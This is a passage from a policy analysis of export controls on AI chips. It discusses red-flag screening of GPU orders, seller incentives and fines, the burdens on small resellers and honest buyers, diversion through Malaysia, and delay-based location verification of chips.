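Published figures from exporters are scarcer. Ansel's *Case Study* describes a trial at a large manufacturer in which AI reviewed more than 62,000 screening alerts with 99% accuracy. Ansel works for the company that sells the software, and he doesn't say how many of the alerts were true matches. If only 0.5% were, a program that dismissed every alert would be 99.5% accurate but miss every true match.

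All of these tests concern matches against a list. Nobody appears to have measured how often an honest GPU buyer declines installation, names a forwarder as consignee or pays through a third party. Large sellers could work this out from their own order records, and BIS could ask them for the results.

### Objections to relying on red flags

BIS publishes its lists of red flags, so smugglers can read them. A smuggler can buy an old company, build a website and rent a proper office for very little money. If this preparation halved the share of diverted orders that raised the flag in the invented example, only 7 of 203 flagged orders, or about 3%, would be diversions. The flags that are cheapest to avoid will lose value first. Power contracts and knowledgeable engineers will stay useful for longer, and sellers can ask for both even if smugglers know the questions. A secret list would be of little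 use to sellers, who need to know what BIS expects of them.

The second objection, that sellers profit from not looking, is harder to answer. For the Lisbon order, the maximum civil fine was 20 times the seller's profit at a 10% margin, so a seller who ignored a diversion would lose money on average if the chance of that fine were above 5%. But if BIS usually fined a tenth of the maximum, the chance of a fine would have to exceed 50%. Epoch's median guess is that a quarter of diverted computing power is discovered, and the original seller's chance of a penalty must be lower, because many diversions happen after a resale.

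If fines were the only penalty, a cynical seller might profit from ignoring red flags, but it would also risk a denial order and prison for its managers. These threats evidently influence some companies, since Super Micro's compliance staff held up sales to a customer worth billions. They are less likely to influence a small firm set up for a few deals. Outside audits would help because they don't depend on the seller's motives.

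Many resellers have only a few employees and no compliance office, but they can manage the time needed if they choose their checks sensibly. A reseller with 50 orders a year would have about ten with the flag in the example, and checking them at two hours each would take half a working week. Getting answers is harder, because a data centre abroad may not return a call from a three-person firm, and such a firm can't afford an auditor for each sale. The server maker or distributor that supplies the reseller has more influence and could make the call itself.

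C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) argues that gaps remain despite the official red flags, and calls for stronger, consistently enforced verification by intermediaries. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, is more concerned about keeping the burden on exporters manageable, because the Commerce Department is stressing enforcement while engaging less with industry. BIS could address both concerns by requiring a few specific checks, such as confirming the installation site, and telling small resellers exactly what would be enough.

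Screening also burdens honest buyers. In the example, 196 of the 210 flagged orders come from honest buyers, and a start-up may lose a data-centre slot or an investor while the seller checks its order. Some buyers also face delays because of their nationality. Under the November 2026 rule, a careful Malaysian cloud company must wait for a licence that a nearby American competitor may not need.

BIS has evidence for its concern about diversion through Malaysia. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion in smuggled chips. But trade statistics don't show which companies are responsible, and an honest firm has little control over what other companies in its country do. Sellers can reduce the unfairness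 by telling new customers at the start which documents they will need. Some unfairness will remain, mostly for young companies and those outside the United States.

### What location checks add after delivery

Export controls assume that somebody can verify a server's use after the sale, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, but sales-stage checks can't follow a server after it leaves. Location verification would fill part of this gap. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge that can be answered only with the chip's secret key, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip in Shenzhen, some 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, couldn't answer a server there in less than 25 milliseconds. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for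 the servers. Nvidia is developing such a system, and a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips passed a House committee in March 2026. The method doesn't work while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and a smuggler may be able to relay messages from an approved site. Rajaraman and colleagues explain that the time limit has to be loose because honest replies vary in speed, and each extra millisecond leaves room for about 100 kilometres of relay. A correct location also doesn't reveal who is using the chip, so a seller still has to ask a cloud company in Johor about its tenants.
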